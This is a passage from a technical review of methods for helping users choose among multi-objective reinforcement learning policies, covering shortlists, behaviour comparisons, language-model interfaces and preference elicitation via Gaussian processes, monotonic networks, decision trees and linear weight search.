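2. It cuts the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and a neural network turns each piece into a vector.
3. It clusters the vectors, so that each cluster contains similar movements.
4. It trains one policy to imitate all the recordings, and then one more policy per cluster with that cluster left out.
5. It compares the returns. If leaving out a cluster raises one objective and lowers another, the movements in that cluster probably helped to set the trade-off.

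One test of this method used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, with equal weights on speed and energy saving. Leaving out one cluster raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy-saving return by 15%. The videos showed that this cluster consisted of short, slow hops. Leaving out another cluster lowered the speed return by 29% and raised the energy-saving return by 11%. But when speed had a weight of 0.75, leaving out any single cluster changed each return by no more than 5%.

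The method explains the imitating policy, which may differ from the original. In the equal-weights test, its speed return was 1,781, compared with 1,975 for the original. The method also has to train an extra policy for every cluster. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) develops a related method that estimates how individual trajectories influence learning across different weights. Explanations like these can help a user understand a policy, but the user still has to decide whether the extra speed is worth the energy.

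### Short representative lists

Another approach is to show the user only a shortlist of policies that represents the whole set. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) compares three measures for choosing the shortlist. Let $S$ be the set of value vectors in the full set and $K$ the set of those on the shortlist.

**Uniformity** is the smallest distance between any two policies on the list. Higher is better, because it means that the list has no near-duplicates:

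$$I_U(K) = \min_{a, b \in K,\ a \neq b}\ \sum_i |a_i - b_i|.$$

**Coverage** is the largest distance from any policy in the full set to the nearest one on the list. Lower is better:

$$I_C(K) = \max_{a \in S}\ \min_{s \in K}\ \sum_i |a_i - s_i|.$$

**Directed coverage**, which Boehmer and Wittmann introduce, counts only the objectives on which the listed policy is worse. Lower is again better:

$$I_{DC}(K) = \max_{a \in S}\ \min_{s \in K}\ \sum_i \max(a_i - s_i,\, 0).$$

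The best shortlists for the four reservoir policies are:

| Length of list | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not defined | C (9.9) | B (4) |
| 2 | A, D (16) | B, D (6) | B, D (2) |
| 3 | A, C, D (6.1) | A, B, D or A, C, D (3.9) | A, B, D (1.4) |

Directed coverage is also an upper bound on the utility a user can lose by choosing from the shortlist, provided the user's utility function is increasing and has Lipschitz constant 1. For {B, D} the bound is 2, and a user who cares only about irrigation loses 2 by getting B instead of A.

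The better list still depends on the user. For users with linear utility functions, {A, D} has the lower maximum loss (1.0). But the user who judges a policy by its lower value loses 3.5 with {A, D} and 0.5 with {B, D}. Policy portfolios, a related idea, are meant to control the loss of utility directly.

Boehmer and Wittmann also checked the measures against five axioms, or formal properties that a good measure might have.

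| Axiom | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monotonicity:** improving a listed policy doesn't remove it from the list | No | No | Yes |
| **ε-split proofness:** splitting a policy into two near-copies doesn't put both on the list or otherwise change the selection | Yes | No | No |
| **Extremism monotonicity:** a listed policy with the highest or lowest value on an objective stays listed if that value becomes more extreme | Yes | No | No |
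| **Standout consistency:** the list includes any policy whose smallest lead over another policy exceeds the largest lead that any policy has over it | No | No | Yes |
| **Outlier consistency:** a list of two or more includes any policy that is further from all the others than they are from each other | No | Yes | No |

No measure meets all five criteria. Failing monotonicity is perhaps the most troubling. Under uniformity or coverage, improving a policy can remove it from the list, because the improvement may move it closer to other policies.

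The measures were then tested on 19 fronts, six of them from multi-objective reinforcement learning. On those six, the lists that were best for uniformity or coverage had average directed coverage 1.7 to 2.5 times the best (lowest) possible value. Adding policies to a short list improved the measures substantially, but the gains shrank considerably as the list grew. This supports showing a short list, but not any particular length, because the experiments scored the lists by formula and didn't test how many policies a person can comfortably compare. Finding the best list is NP-hard with three or more objectives, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

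### Similar values, different behaviour

The main objection to choosing by value vectors is that they can hide what a policy does, as in the submarine example. The workflow that Mone and colleagues use to flag such cases has three steps:

1. **Record the policies.** The workflow records 50 trajectories for each policy in the set.
2. **Describe the behaviour.** A neural network called an encoder turns each trajectory into three numbers, using the states and actions but not the rewards. Training teaches it to place similar trajectories close together. The average over a policy's 50 trajectories gives one point in "behaviour space".
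3. **Compare the two spaces.** The workflow checks whether policies that are neighbours on the Pareto front are also neighbours in behaviour space. It flags pairs that are close on the front but far apart in behaviour, and a person watches five runs of each flagged policy.

Two scores summarise the third step. Continuity falls when neighbours on the front behave differently:

$$C = 1 - \frac{P}{P_{\max}}, \qquad P = \sum_i\ \sum_{j \in F_i,\ j \notin B_i} \big(r_i(j) - k\big).$$

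Here $F_i$ and $B_i$ are the $k$ policies nearest to policy $i$ on the front and in behaviour space, respectively. The rank $r_i(j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the closest policy to $i$ in behaviour. With $N$ policies, the divisor is $P_{\max} = Nk(2N - 3k - 1)/2$, the largest possible value of $P$ when $k$ is less than half of $N$. The paper uses $k = 2$, so a policy that is one of $i$'s two nearest neighbours on the front but only its tenth-nearest in behaviour adds 8 to the sum.

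Trustworthiness is the same measure with the two spaces swapped, so it falls when policies that behave alike are far apart on the front. Both scores are 1 when the neighbourhoods match perfectly. Low continuity is the more direct warning for someone choosing from a front, because it means a small step along the front can bring a large change in behaviour.

| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
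| Left-Right Deep Sea Treasure | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth Deep Sea Treasure | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MO-HalfCheetah, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| MO-Hopper, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The first two tasks are versions of the submarine problem, designed so that the right answer was known in advance. In the Left-Right version, described earlier, treasures lie on both sides of the starting point. In the Smooth version, the treasures lie along a descending curve and behaviour changes gradually. The scores clearly separated the two versions and were close to the scores from a hand-made description of behaviour, which counted the submarine's moves left, right and down.

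MO-HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot with two objectives, and MO-Hopper is a simulated hopping robot with three. Their high scores suggest that nearby policies usually behave alike. But the workflow flagged neighbouring policies 50 and 51 in MO-Hopper, and the difference was easy to see in the videos. Policy 50 lunges forward with large movements, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves smoothly. Several other flagged pairs showed the same contrast. In MO-HalfCheetah, the differences between policies 12 and 13 were hard to see even when someone looked for them.

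Two policies can differ in important ways even when the average score is high. Individual pairs matter more to the user than the average, because the user will run only one policy.

The workflow still leaves a person to judge whether a difference matters. A lunging robot, for example, might be fine in an empty warehouse but dangerous near people. The results also depend on the encoder and its hand-tuned settings. In the Smooth task, every step along the front should have produced the same change in behaviour, but the measured changes ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. With more than two objectives, the order in which the workflow compares neighbouring policies is only approximate.

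### When an objective is missing

Choosing by value vectors assumes that the listed objectives include everything the user cares about. Osika and colleagues (2024) give an example where this assumption fails, in which two water-management policies have similar expected returns but very different disaster risks. One might cause a little flooding every year, and the other a single catastrophic flood every few decades.

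A user who watches policies 50 and 51 may realise that they care about smooth movement, which the original objectives omit. They can then choose the smoother policy, or add an objective for smoothness and train again. Mone and colleagues point out that adding this objective can be hard because movement style is difficult to express as a reward.

But the user can compare only the policies that are still in the set. Suppose two versions of B have the value vector (8, 5), and one releases water at night without warning the town. A Pareto coverage set needs only one policy for each value vector, so the algorithm may keep the dangerous version and discard the other. It would also discard a safer policy with the value vector (7.9, 4.9), because B dominates it. The user might notice the problem with the remaining policy, but they would have to change the objectives and train again to get a better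 one.

### Asking for policies in plain language

A user can also explore the trade-offs through conversation. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system for general optimisation problems in which the user types requests such as "find a solution between 2 and 3". A language model translates each request into weights, targets or priorities for the objectives. An ordinary optimisation program finds a matching solution, and the language model explains the result and prompts the user for feedback. The system creates solutions on request, so it does not need to compute the full set first.

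Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with an AI agent in place of a human user. The agent had a hidden value function and could learn how much it liked a solution only by seeing it. On average, it reviewed 5 to 7 solutions with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with two established interactive methods. The quality of the final choices made with ParetoChat was less consistent, and with non-linear value functions it had the worst average result on all four types of problem. On problems with three objectives and a linear value function, asking the agent to continue for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found the best solution from 1 to 9.

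The translation can also go wrong. In a courier-scheduling problem with 449 orders, a user asked three times to minimise delivery delay. Each time, the system gave delay most of the weight but not absolute priority. It gave delay absolute priority only after the user asked for the "lexicographic method", a technical term that users of such a system shouldn't need to know.

ParetoChat assumes that the listed objectives are complete and has no systematic way to detect hidden ones. The test gave the agent a fixed value function from the start, so it didn't measure how well the system helps people who are still forming their preferences. Ceyhan acknowledges that real users may learn what they want along the way and stop once a solution seems good enough.

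### Do these tools improve people's choices?

None of these works shows that a tool helps users choose better policies from a set produced by multi-objective reinforcement learning. Osika and colleagues (2024) call user studies a "critical next step" for their grouping method. Rajapakse and colleagues, Boehmer and Wittmann, and Mone and colleagues report no tests in which users chose policies. In their 2023 survey, Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of what decision-makers need and noted that much of the work relies on researchers' assumptions.

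The evidence from neighbouring fields is indirect. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated its tasks, and a new type of policy summary improved their answers. This suggests that the summaries helped participants understand the policies, but they didn't choose a policy to run. Oprean, Spence and colleagues, in *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, note that little is known about the role these diagrams play in human decisions. Zintgraf and colleagues worked with the city of Amsterdam on a traffic problem, but they tested a method that learns preferences by asking questions.

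The quality of a choice is also hard to measure, because selection loss depends on the user's utility function, which is unknown. Researchers could assign each participant a utility function, for example by telling them to value flood protection twice as much as irrigation, and then calculate the loss. But this would mainly test whether people can read the display, since they wouldn't have to work out what they wanted. Osika and colleagues (2024) propose giving participants a problem description and a set of policies, with and without information about groups and behaviour, to see which format leads to better decisions. Such a study could also check whether people make the same choice when the format changes, and whether they still want the policy they chose after watching it run.

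## Learning a flexible utility function from rankings and comparisons

A user who can't take in a whole solution set may still be able to say which of two policies they prefer. Preference elicitation uses answers like these to work out which policy in the set suits the user best. Some methods assume little about the utility function except that more of each objective is better, so they can serve both a user who adds up weighted objectives and one who judges a policy by its lowest objective value.

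Zintgraf and colleagues ask users to compare options instead of scoring them. A score such as 0.4 is an unnatural way to express a preference, and the same person may give a different score in a different mood. Comparisons are easier to make and usually more consistent over time.

### Finding the best policy without a model

If the set is finite and the user never makes a mistake, elicitation needs no model of the user. The system shows two policies, keeps the preferred one and compares it with the next, until none remain. Each answer eliminates one policy, so finding the best of $N$ policies takes $N - 1$ comparisons, whatever the utility function. In the reservoir example, the user who judges a policy by its lower value would choose B over A, C over B and C over D. If all the policies are undominated and the system assumes only that more is better, no method can guarantee finding the best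 one with fewer answers.

On the Nile problem, the sets from the three general-purpose algorithms would take about 8, 40 and 50 comparisons, and the specialised method's set would take 326. Comparing every pair would take far more. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) gives the example of 15 alternatives, which form 105 pairs, although 14 comparisons are enough to find the best one.

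Any more complicated method has to improve on this baseline. It could ask fewer questions by using the user's answers about some policies to predict their opinion of similar ones. It could also allow for mistaken answers, or search an infinite set, such as all random mixtures of the policies.

### Allowing for mistakes

Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the user compares slightly distorted versions of the true utilities. The user prefers $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_2$, written $\mathbf{v}_1 \succ \mathbf{v}_2$, when

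$$u(\mathbf{v}_1) + \varepsilon_1 > u(\mathbf{v}_2) + \varepsilon_2,$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of this answer is therefore

$$P(\mathbf{v}_1 \succ \mathbf{v}_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{v}_1) - u(\mathbf{v}_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This formula is known as the probit likelihood.

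Suppose the user who judges by the lower value has $\sigma = 0.5$. They almost always prefer C (5.5) to A (1), but prefer C to B (5) only 76% of the time. With the $N - 1$ method, one wrong answer would eliminate C for good. Choosing B over C would lose only 0.5 in utility, since people mostly confuse policies of similar utility, but small losses can add up over a long series of comparisons.

### A Gaussian process as a model of the user

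To predict preferences for policies that the user hasn't compared, Zintgraf and colleagues model the utility function with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions. It gives every value vector an expected utility and a measure of uncertainty, and a function called the kernel determines how closely the utilities of two vectors are related. They use the squared exponential kernel:

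$$k(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{v}') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}' \rVert^2}{2\varphi}\right).$$

Vectors that are close together have similar utilities, and $\varphi$ controls how far this similarity extends. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the distribution:

$$P(u \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(u) \prod_m P(\mathbf{v}_m \succ \mathbf{v}'_m \mid u).$$

The result has no simple exact form, so the algorithm approximates it with a normal distribution centred on its peak (the Laplace approximation).

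For example, suppose every reservoir policy starts with an expected utility of 0 and a variance of 1, with $\varphi = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If the user prefers B to A, the expected utilities become 0.45 for B, −0.45 for A, 0.41 for C and 0.05 for D. The user has said nothing about C, but its estimate rises almost as much as B's because their value vectors are close. The scale is arbitrary, since comparisons depend only on differences in utility.

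The algorithm then chooses the next policy to ask about by its expected improvement:

$$\text{EI}(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(u(\mathbf{v}) - u_{\text{best}},\, 0)\big],$$

where $u_{\text{best}}$ is the estimated utility of the best policy so far. A policy can score well because its expected utility is high or because its utility is very uncertain. In the example, C scores about 0.35 and D about 0.23, so the system asks about C next.

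Zintgraf and colleagues consider only achievable policies at this step. Asking about an impossible reservoir policy worth (10, 9) would waste the user's time and could raise false hopes. (Their printed definition of the solution set has an inequality the wrong way round. It should require the user's best policy in the set to have at least as much utility as every other policy.)

### Using the assumption that more is better

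An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't assume that utility rises with each objective, so with little data it could predict that a user would prefer less flood protection for the same irrigation. Zintgraf and colleagues use two techniques to make such predictions less likely.

Before the first question, the model uses a linear prior mean, which estimates utility as an equally weighted sum of the objectives. For the reservoir, this gives 6.5 for B, 5.95 for C and 5.5 for both A and D, so the search starts with balanced policies. This is a poor estimate for a user who cares only about flood protection and would choose D. The user's answers can correct it, but it can still hinder the search, so the algorithm drops the linear prior mean after a few questions.

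**Virtual comparisons.** The ideal point combines the highest value of each objective, and the nadir point combines the lowest. For the reservoir, they are (10, 9) and (2, 1). Whenever the algorithm selects a policy, it adds two virtual comparisons to its data without asking the user: the ideal point beats the policy, and the policy beats the nadir point. This pushes the model towards a utility that rises with each objective but doesn't guarantee it everywhere. For example, the model could still rank the dominated policy worth (7, 4) above B.

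### Four types of question

Every elicitation session starts with two policies, and each later question adds one more. The query types differ in what the user does with the new policy. The table shows the results after the user has seen seven policies, assuming they answer consistently.

| Query type | What the user does | Comparisons given to the model | Pairs whose order is then known, out of 21 |
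|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Compares the new policy with the current winner | 6 | 6 to 21 |
| Ranking | Inserts the new policy into a full ranking | 6 | 21 |
| Clustering | Picks one best policy and sorts the rest into, say, three good and three bad ones | 12 | 15 |
| Top-rank | Ranks the top three and leaves the rest in one group | 6 | 15 |

Pairwise questions reveal least when the first policy keeps winning, because the user then never compares the losing policies with each other. A ranking always puts all seven policies in order, but it takes more thought, since placing the seventh among the six already ranked can take three mental comparisons.

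Users can rearrange their earlier rankings and groups. If a new answer contradicts an old one, the algorithm keeps both. Removing the contradictions made no significant difference in the experiments.

### Tests with simulated users

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested their methods on simulated users with known utility functions of the form

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i w_i f_i(v_i).$$

Each $f_i$ is a randomly chosen rising curve, either a polynomial or a series of smooth steps, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The main tests used five objectives, random solution sets and 100 runs per method.

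Both monotonicity aids improved the results. The linear prior mean gave the search a fast start, but when it was kept on, performance eventually fell below that of a model without it. The best combination used the linear prior mean for the first five questions and virtual comparisons throughout.

Pairwise questions did worst at both noise levels ($\sigma = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$), leading to good policies more slowly and levelling off at a lower utility. Ranking was generally best, although its lead over clustering and top-rank wasn't significant at the higher noise level. Zintgraf and colleagues think that rankings give a better picture of the whole utility function, which helps the algorithm choose what to ask about next.

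The simulation favoured ranking in two ways. It measured progress per question, although a ranking question takes more work to answer. It also drew fresh noise for every policy each time the simulated user made a ranking, so the model received repeated noisy evaluations of the old policies, whereas a pairwise question gave new evaluations of only the current winner and the new policy. Real people who insert one new policy into an existing ranking may not reconsider the others.

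The simulated utility functions were also limited in form. They add up separate contributions from each objective, so they can't represent a user who judges a policy by the lower of its objective values.

### Tests with people

In the user study, 50 online participants chose among 50 job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. They acted out a persona whose preferences the researchers described in words, based on a mathematical utility function. Each participant spent one minute on each of three query types, in random order. The study left out top-rank questions and both monotonicity aids.

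Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in a minute, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three types reached similar utility, so ranking didn't show the advantage it had in the simulations. Most participants found the effort acceptable, though slightly more complained about ranking than about the other types. They felt best understood with pairwise questions, but most often named ranking as the type they would want in a decision tool. Clustering was the least popular.

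Because the participants followed a persona, the study couldn't show whether the questions help people who are still working out what they want.

Later studies also found mixed results for query types. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most of the ten experts found comparing groups of video clips more efficient than comparing pairs, but the group method took more mental effort. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) tested a method in which users set numerical limits and targets with sliders. It led to better choices than full rankings and pairwise questions, although the advantage over pairwise questions was borderline ($p = 0.05$). Its advantage over partial rankings wasn't significant. Participants trusted the sliders most but also found them the most demanding, with an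 average effort rating of 3.75. They rated full rankings as less demanding than pairwise questions (2.25 versus 2.75).

### Choosing traffic-light settings in Amsterdam

Zintgraf and colleagues also worked with the city of Amsterdam to try their system on a real traffic control problem. The city's software simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic in one of its busiest areas under 256 control settings, with ten runs for each setting. Eleven objectives measured delays and queues for different directions and types of traffic. After the researchers removed the dominated settings, 75 remained.

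Two of the city's traffic experts searched these settings with pairwise questions and with rankings, and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22, in 4:06 minutes | 20, in 2:37 minutes |
| Ranking questions | 8, in 1:43 minutes | 12, in 6:14 minutes |
| Preferred method | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts stopped well before the 74 comparisons that the $N - 1$ method would have taken. But nobody knew their true utility functions, and a better setting may have been among those they never saw. Ranking took about half as many questions as pairwise comparison, but the two experts together spent slightly longer on it (7:57 minutes compared with 6:43). Each expert was slower with whichever method they used first.

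The two experts chose the same setting with rankings but different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one of them changed their choice with the type of question. Perhaps the pairwise search stopped too soon, or that expert saw little difference between the two settings. The agreement under ranking is encouraging, but the setting they agreed on may not be the best one for either of them.

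Eleven objectives may also be too many for people to compare. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) limit their tests to five objectives, citing findings that people can't make valid overall comparisons beyond that number.

Both experts found the system useful, but none of the three experiments compared the Gaussian process with the $N - 1$ method, so they don't show how much the model contributed.

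### Building monotonicity into the model

Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, use a similar model while the agent is still learning what its actions do. Their algorithm, GUTS, first removes options that currently appear dominated. It then samples two utility functions from the Gaussian process and asks the user a question only if the functions have different best options and the difference between those options is statistically significant. A finished Pareto front has no dominated policies to remove, but checking whether the sampled functions have different best options would still avoid some unnecessary questions.

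In one test with five options, the user preferred the balanced option (0.4, 0.4), which no weighted sum would select. GUTS settled on it, but an earlier algorithm that assumed linear utility did not. On random problems with 20 options and two objectives, GUTS accumulated only 5.8% more regret over 1,500 choices than an algorithm that was given the utility function. The gap grew with four and six objectives. GUTS worked with noise of up to 10% of the best option's utility but became unstable at 20%, when a series of wrong answers could lead it to keep choosing an inferior option.

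Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, work on monotonicity inside the Gaussian process. At a number of selected points, they tell the model that utility almost certainly doesn't fall as an objective rises:

$$P\!\left(\text{rising in objective } i \,\Big|\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v_i}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\nu}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v_i}\right), \qquad \nu = 10^{-6}.$$

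With such a small $\nu$, even a slight downward slope has a probability close to zero. This constrains the slope directly, unlike virtual comparisons with two distant points. But it applies only at the selected points, so it still only approximates monotonicity everywhere.

On two test problems with complicated utility functions, a simpler model with one weight per objective did no better than this monotone Gaussian process. Ozaki and colleagues warn that the flexible model may need more answers.

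They also introduce a new question type, the improvement request, in which the user names the objective that most needs to improve. At B, worth (8, 5), the user who judges by the lower value would name flood protection. They model this answer as evidence that utility rises faster with flood protection than with irrigation at that point. With 11 objectives, one answer gives ten such comparisons. However, the answer depends on the units, because the user has to imagine equal-sized improvements in objectives that may have nothing in common.

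Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, guarantee monotonicity by using neural networks in which every weight is positive. A higher input can then never lower the output. They train eight networks on the same comparisons from different starting points, and the spread of the networks' predictions measures the uncertainty. To choose a question, the system looks for a pair whose better member has the highest expected utility:

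$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(\mathbf{v}_1),\, u(\mathbf{v}_2)\}\big].$$

Wang and colleagues tested the networks on six design problems with simulated users. The networks beat a Gaussian process on all six. A linear model did slightly better than the networks when the true utility function was linear, and worse otherwise. Removing the monotonicity constraint made the networks worse, which is the clearest evidence that assuming monotonicity helps. But the unconstrained networks still beat the Gaussian process, so monotonicity explains only part of the improvement.

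These results provide less evidence about selection than they seem to. Ozaki and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measure the gap between the best possible design and the best design the algorithm has evaluated so far. This gap is coverage loss, which doesn't account for the user's final choice.

### Models that the user can read

A Gaussian process or a neural network can recommend a policy without giving a reason the user can understand. In *DT-PBO*, Leenders, Quadt and colleagues (2025) instead use a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no rules about the objectives. They cite a study in which users who had explanations found their preferred option in fewer steps.

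The tree learns its rules directly from comparisons. For each possible threshold on an objective, it scores how well the threshold separates winners from losers:

$$S = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\right|.$$

$Z_i$ is 1 if the winner of comparison $i$ is above the threshold and the loser below, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are on the same side. The tree splits at the threshold with the highest score, then repeats the process within each part, using only the comparisons that fall entirely inside it.

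Suppose the user who judges by the lower value has compared all six pairs of reservoir policies, so the ranking is C, B, D, A. A threshold of 3 on flood protection scores 3/6, because A loses all three of its comparisons. Higher thresholds score 2/6 and 1/6. After that split, a threshold of 7.7 separates D from B and C, and a threshold of 5.7 then separates C from B. The tree therefore recommends flood protection between 5.7 and 7.7, which only C offers. (Thresholds on irrigation would score equally well here, because irrigation falls as flood protection rises.)

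The rule is easy to read but also easy to misunderstand. The real problem with D is its low irrigation, but a reader could take the rule to mean that too much flood protection is bad. The same thing happened when Quadt and colleagues applied the tree to car design. One objective was to minimise weight, but the final rule favoured cars of at least 1,676 kg because heavier designs did better on crash safety. The tree doesn't enforce monotonicity, and the researchers suggest adding it in future work.

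Leenders and colleagues tested their tree on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They answered the system's questions from each person's stored ranking, so the answers were always consistent, and the baseline $N - 1$ method would have found each person's favourite in nine questions. Both the tree and a Gaussian process needed fewer than nine in about 70% of cases, though with only ten options there were few questions to save.

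Quadt and colleagues then used the tree to guide a search for new solutions, with simulated users who answered one question per objective in each of four rounds. They compared it with an ordinary search that asked no questions. With four objectives, the tree improved the average solution by 41%, but the best solution in its final set was 7% worse for the user than the ordinary search's best. A method based on a Gaussian process improved the average by 48%, but its best solution was 76% worse. Both methods narrowed the search around what the user seemed to want, and could lose the user's favourite solution as a result. Asking questions about a finished set avoids this risk, because a wrong guess doesn't remove any policies from the set.

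### When to stop asking

Using a model reduces the number of questions only if someone stops the process early. The $N - 1$ method ends after $N - 1$ questions, but a model may find the user's favourite without anyone knowing it. In the sushi test, the researchers could check each recommendation against the stored ranking, while the Amsterdam experts had to rely on their own judgement.

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* studies an algorithm that updates its ranking after every answer, then asks about the first pair near the top that the user has not yet compared. Updating the ranking helped most when there were many alternatives and few questions. Stopping once the estimated risk of a wrong choice was tolerable greatly reduced the number of questions, but only if the model's uncertainty estimates were reasonably accurate.

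Gaussian processes may give unreliable probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that their Gaussian process predicted users' answers fairly well, but its probabilities were less reliable than those of either of the two neural-network models they tested. A system that relied on those probabilities could stop asking questions too soon, or keep asking after it had found the best policy.

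## Assuming a weighted sum and searching for the weights

A Gaussian process or a neural network has to learn the whole shape of the user's utility function from a few dozen answers. If the function is a weighted sum, only the weights have to be learned. The weights sum to 1, so the two-objective reservoir problem has one unknown weight and the four-objective Nile problem has three.

### The case for a linear utility function

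Besides having few unknowns, linear functions are easy to optimise. The weighted sum of a policy's values equals the expected total of the weighted rewards:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\big].$$

Once the system has the weights, it can treat $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ as a single reward and use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. This doesn't work for $\min(V_1, V_2)$, because no single per-step reward adds up to the lower of the two totals.

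An algorithm can even collect all its data before the weights are known. The one in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses a simulator to sample every action in every state the same number of times. It can then compute a nearly optimal policy for any weights without using the simulator again.

Linearity also makes it possible to prove how many questions a system needs, because each answer has a simple geometric meaning.

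### How each answer narrows the weights

If a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ prefers $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{y}$, then

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}) \geq 0.$$

With two objectives, the possible weights form a line from 0 to 1, and each answer cuts off one end. Suppose the system asks the reservoir user to choose between B and D, which tie at $w = 0.4$. If the user chooses D, their weight on irrigation is at most 0.4, and the search ends because D is the best of the four policies for all such weights. If they choose B, the system asks about A and B, which tie at $w = 2/3$, and the answer shows which of the two is best. Two questions are enough for any user with a linear utility function, while the $N - 1$ method needs three for the four policies. The system doesn't need the exact weight, because B is best for every weight between 0.4 and 2/3.

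The search avoids more questions as the set grows. With two objectives, each policy in a convex coverage set is best for one range of weights, so asking the user to compare two neighbouring policies in the middle rules out about half of the set. A set of 51 policies would need at most 6 questions instead of 50.

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. For example, if a user prefers (6, 4, 5) to (4, 7, 5), then $2w_1 \geq 3w_2$, which leaves 40% of the triangle. With more objectives, the possible weights form a higher-dimensional polyhedron, and each answer cuts it along a flat surface.

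Market researchers have long used this idea to learn what customers value in a product. Their polyhedral method chooses each question to cut the remaining region roughly in half. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and that nobody had proved that the region shrinks to a single point. They ask questions in rounds, with one cut for each unknown weight and all the cuts in a round at right angles to each other. They prove that each round shrinks the region's diameter by at least a constant factor if the user makes no mistakes. In their experiments with linear utility, the new method converged about as fast as the old one.

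*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that a system can learn the weights efficiently if it chooses the questions itself, even when some answers are wrong. If it has to rely on comparisons that someone else collected, it may be unable to recover the weights even when every answer is correct. For example, A and D tie at $w = 0.5$, so repeated comparisons of A and D show only whether the weight is above or below 0.5. In either case, B and one other policy could still be the best choice.

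### A user whom no weights describe

The user who judges a policy by its lower value would choose B over D and then over A. The system would recommend B without ever offering C, which the user would have preferred.

The system could not detect the problem from the user's answers so far, because any weight between 0.4 and 2/3 fits all of them. A question about B and C would expose it. Choosing C over B implies a weight of at most 0.36, but choosing B over D implies at least 0.4, so no weight fits both choices. A system that assumes linearity has no reason to ask this question, since C is never the best policy for a user with linear utility. If it did ask, it might still treat the contradiction as a mistake in the user's answers.

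### A lower bound for arbitrary increasing functions

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, defend the linear assumption partly with a proof that very flexible utility functions can be intractable. The options in their theorem are all the points with non-negative coordinates at distance 1 from the origin, in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is even. Two users have increasing utility functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ that take only the values 0 and 1. Consider any procedure that, for every such pair of functions, finds an exact maximiser of $u_1 + u_2$ with probability at least 2/3. In the worst case, it needs

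$$2^{\Omega(d)}$$

bits of communication, which means that the number of bits grows at least exponentially with the number of objectives.

The proof uses the points that have equal amounts of half the objectives and none of the rest. There are 6 such points with 4 objectives, 252 with 10 and 184,756 with 20. None of these points dominates another, so an increasing utility function can assign 1 to any subset of them and 0 to the rest. Each of the two users can therefore have an arbitrary list of acceptable points. To maximise the sum of their utilities, the procedure has to find a point on both lists if there is one, and earlier results show that this takes a number of bits proportional to the number of points. A comparison with three possible answers conveys at most 1.6 bits, so the number of questions also grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

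The difficulty in the theorem comes from the number of candidate points, which grows very quickly as objectives are added, so it doesn't apply to choosing from a short list. A finished solution set has a fixed number of policies, $N$, and a single user can find their favourite with $N - 1$ comparisons, however many objectives there are. Even the two users in the theorem could settle on one of 51 policies fairly easily. One could mark each policy as acceptable or not, using 51 bits, and the other could then make the best joint choice.

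The theorem also requires an exact maximiser for functions that jump from 0 to 1, so it doesn't rule out finding a nearly optimal policy for a user with a smooth utility function. The theorem is a good reason to assume some structure, but a weighted sum is only one option. Zintgraf and colleagues' simulated users, for example, had a separate curve for each objective.

### Cutting planes, then sieving

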